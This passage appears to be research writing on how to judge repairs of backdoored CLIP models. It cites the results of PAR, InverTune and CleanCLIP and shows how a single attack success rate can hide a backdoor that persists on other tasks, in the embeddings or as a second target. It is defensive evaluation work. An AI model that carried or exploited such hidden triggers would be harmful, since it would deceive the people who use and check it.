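An attack success rate applies only to the trigger and task tested, so a repair that looks fairly successful on one task can leave the backdoor working on another. In a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 encoder and a backdoor activated by faint triangles, PAR cut attack success on ImageNet classification from 99.7% to 15.9%. When Singh and colleagues used the same repaired model to retrieve captions for COCO images, the attacker's caption still appeared among the top five results for 91.5% of images containing the trigger.

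The two tests differ in the task and in what counts as a successful attack. In classification, the attack succeeds only if the model ranks the target first, so a repair that pushes the target down to second place scores perfectly, even though a system that shows users several results would still display it. InverTune does well on the stricter test of whether the target stays out of the top ten. After its repair, the target ranked in the top ten of 1,000 ImageNet classes for at most 3.4% of triggered pictures, compared with 1% expected by chance.

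A model can also keep responding internally to the trigger after the trigger's visible effect is gone. Bansal and colleagues measured the squared distance between a picture's embeddings with and without a blended trigger, which averaged 0.4 in a clean CLIP model and 1.62 in the poisoned one. CleanCLIP reduced it to 0.57. Supervised fine-tuning on ImageNet eliminated the attack by the usual measure but left a distance of 0.71. That fine-tuning reshapes the whole embedding space, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the encoder clearly still reacts to the trigger.

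A model may also have more than one backdoor. InverTune picks one target and recovers one trigger for it, so a backdoor with another target could survive. Natural backdoors may also remain after repair, and Liu and colleagues found them harder to fix than planted ones.

All these success rates come from researchers who planted the trigger and could use it to test the repaired model. A real defender has at best a reconstruction of the trigger, and a model tuned to stop responding to that reconstruction will pass a test that uses it. Running a detector again on the repaired model is a better check if the detector looks for a different sign of the backdoor from the one the repair suppressed. Even then, a clean result may only mean that the repair removed this sign too, without removing the backdoor.
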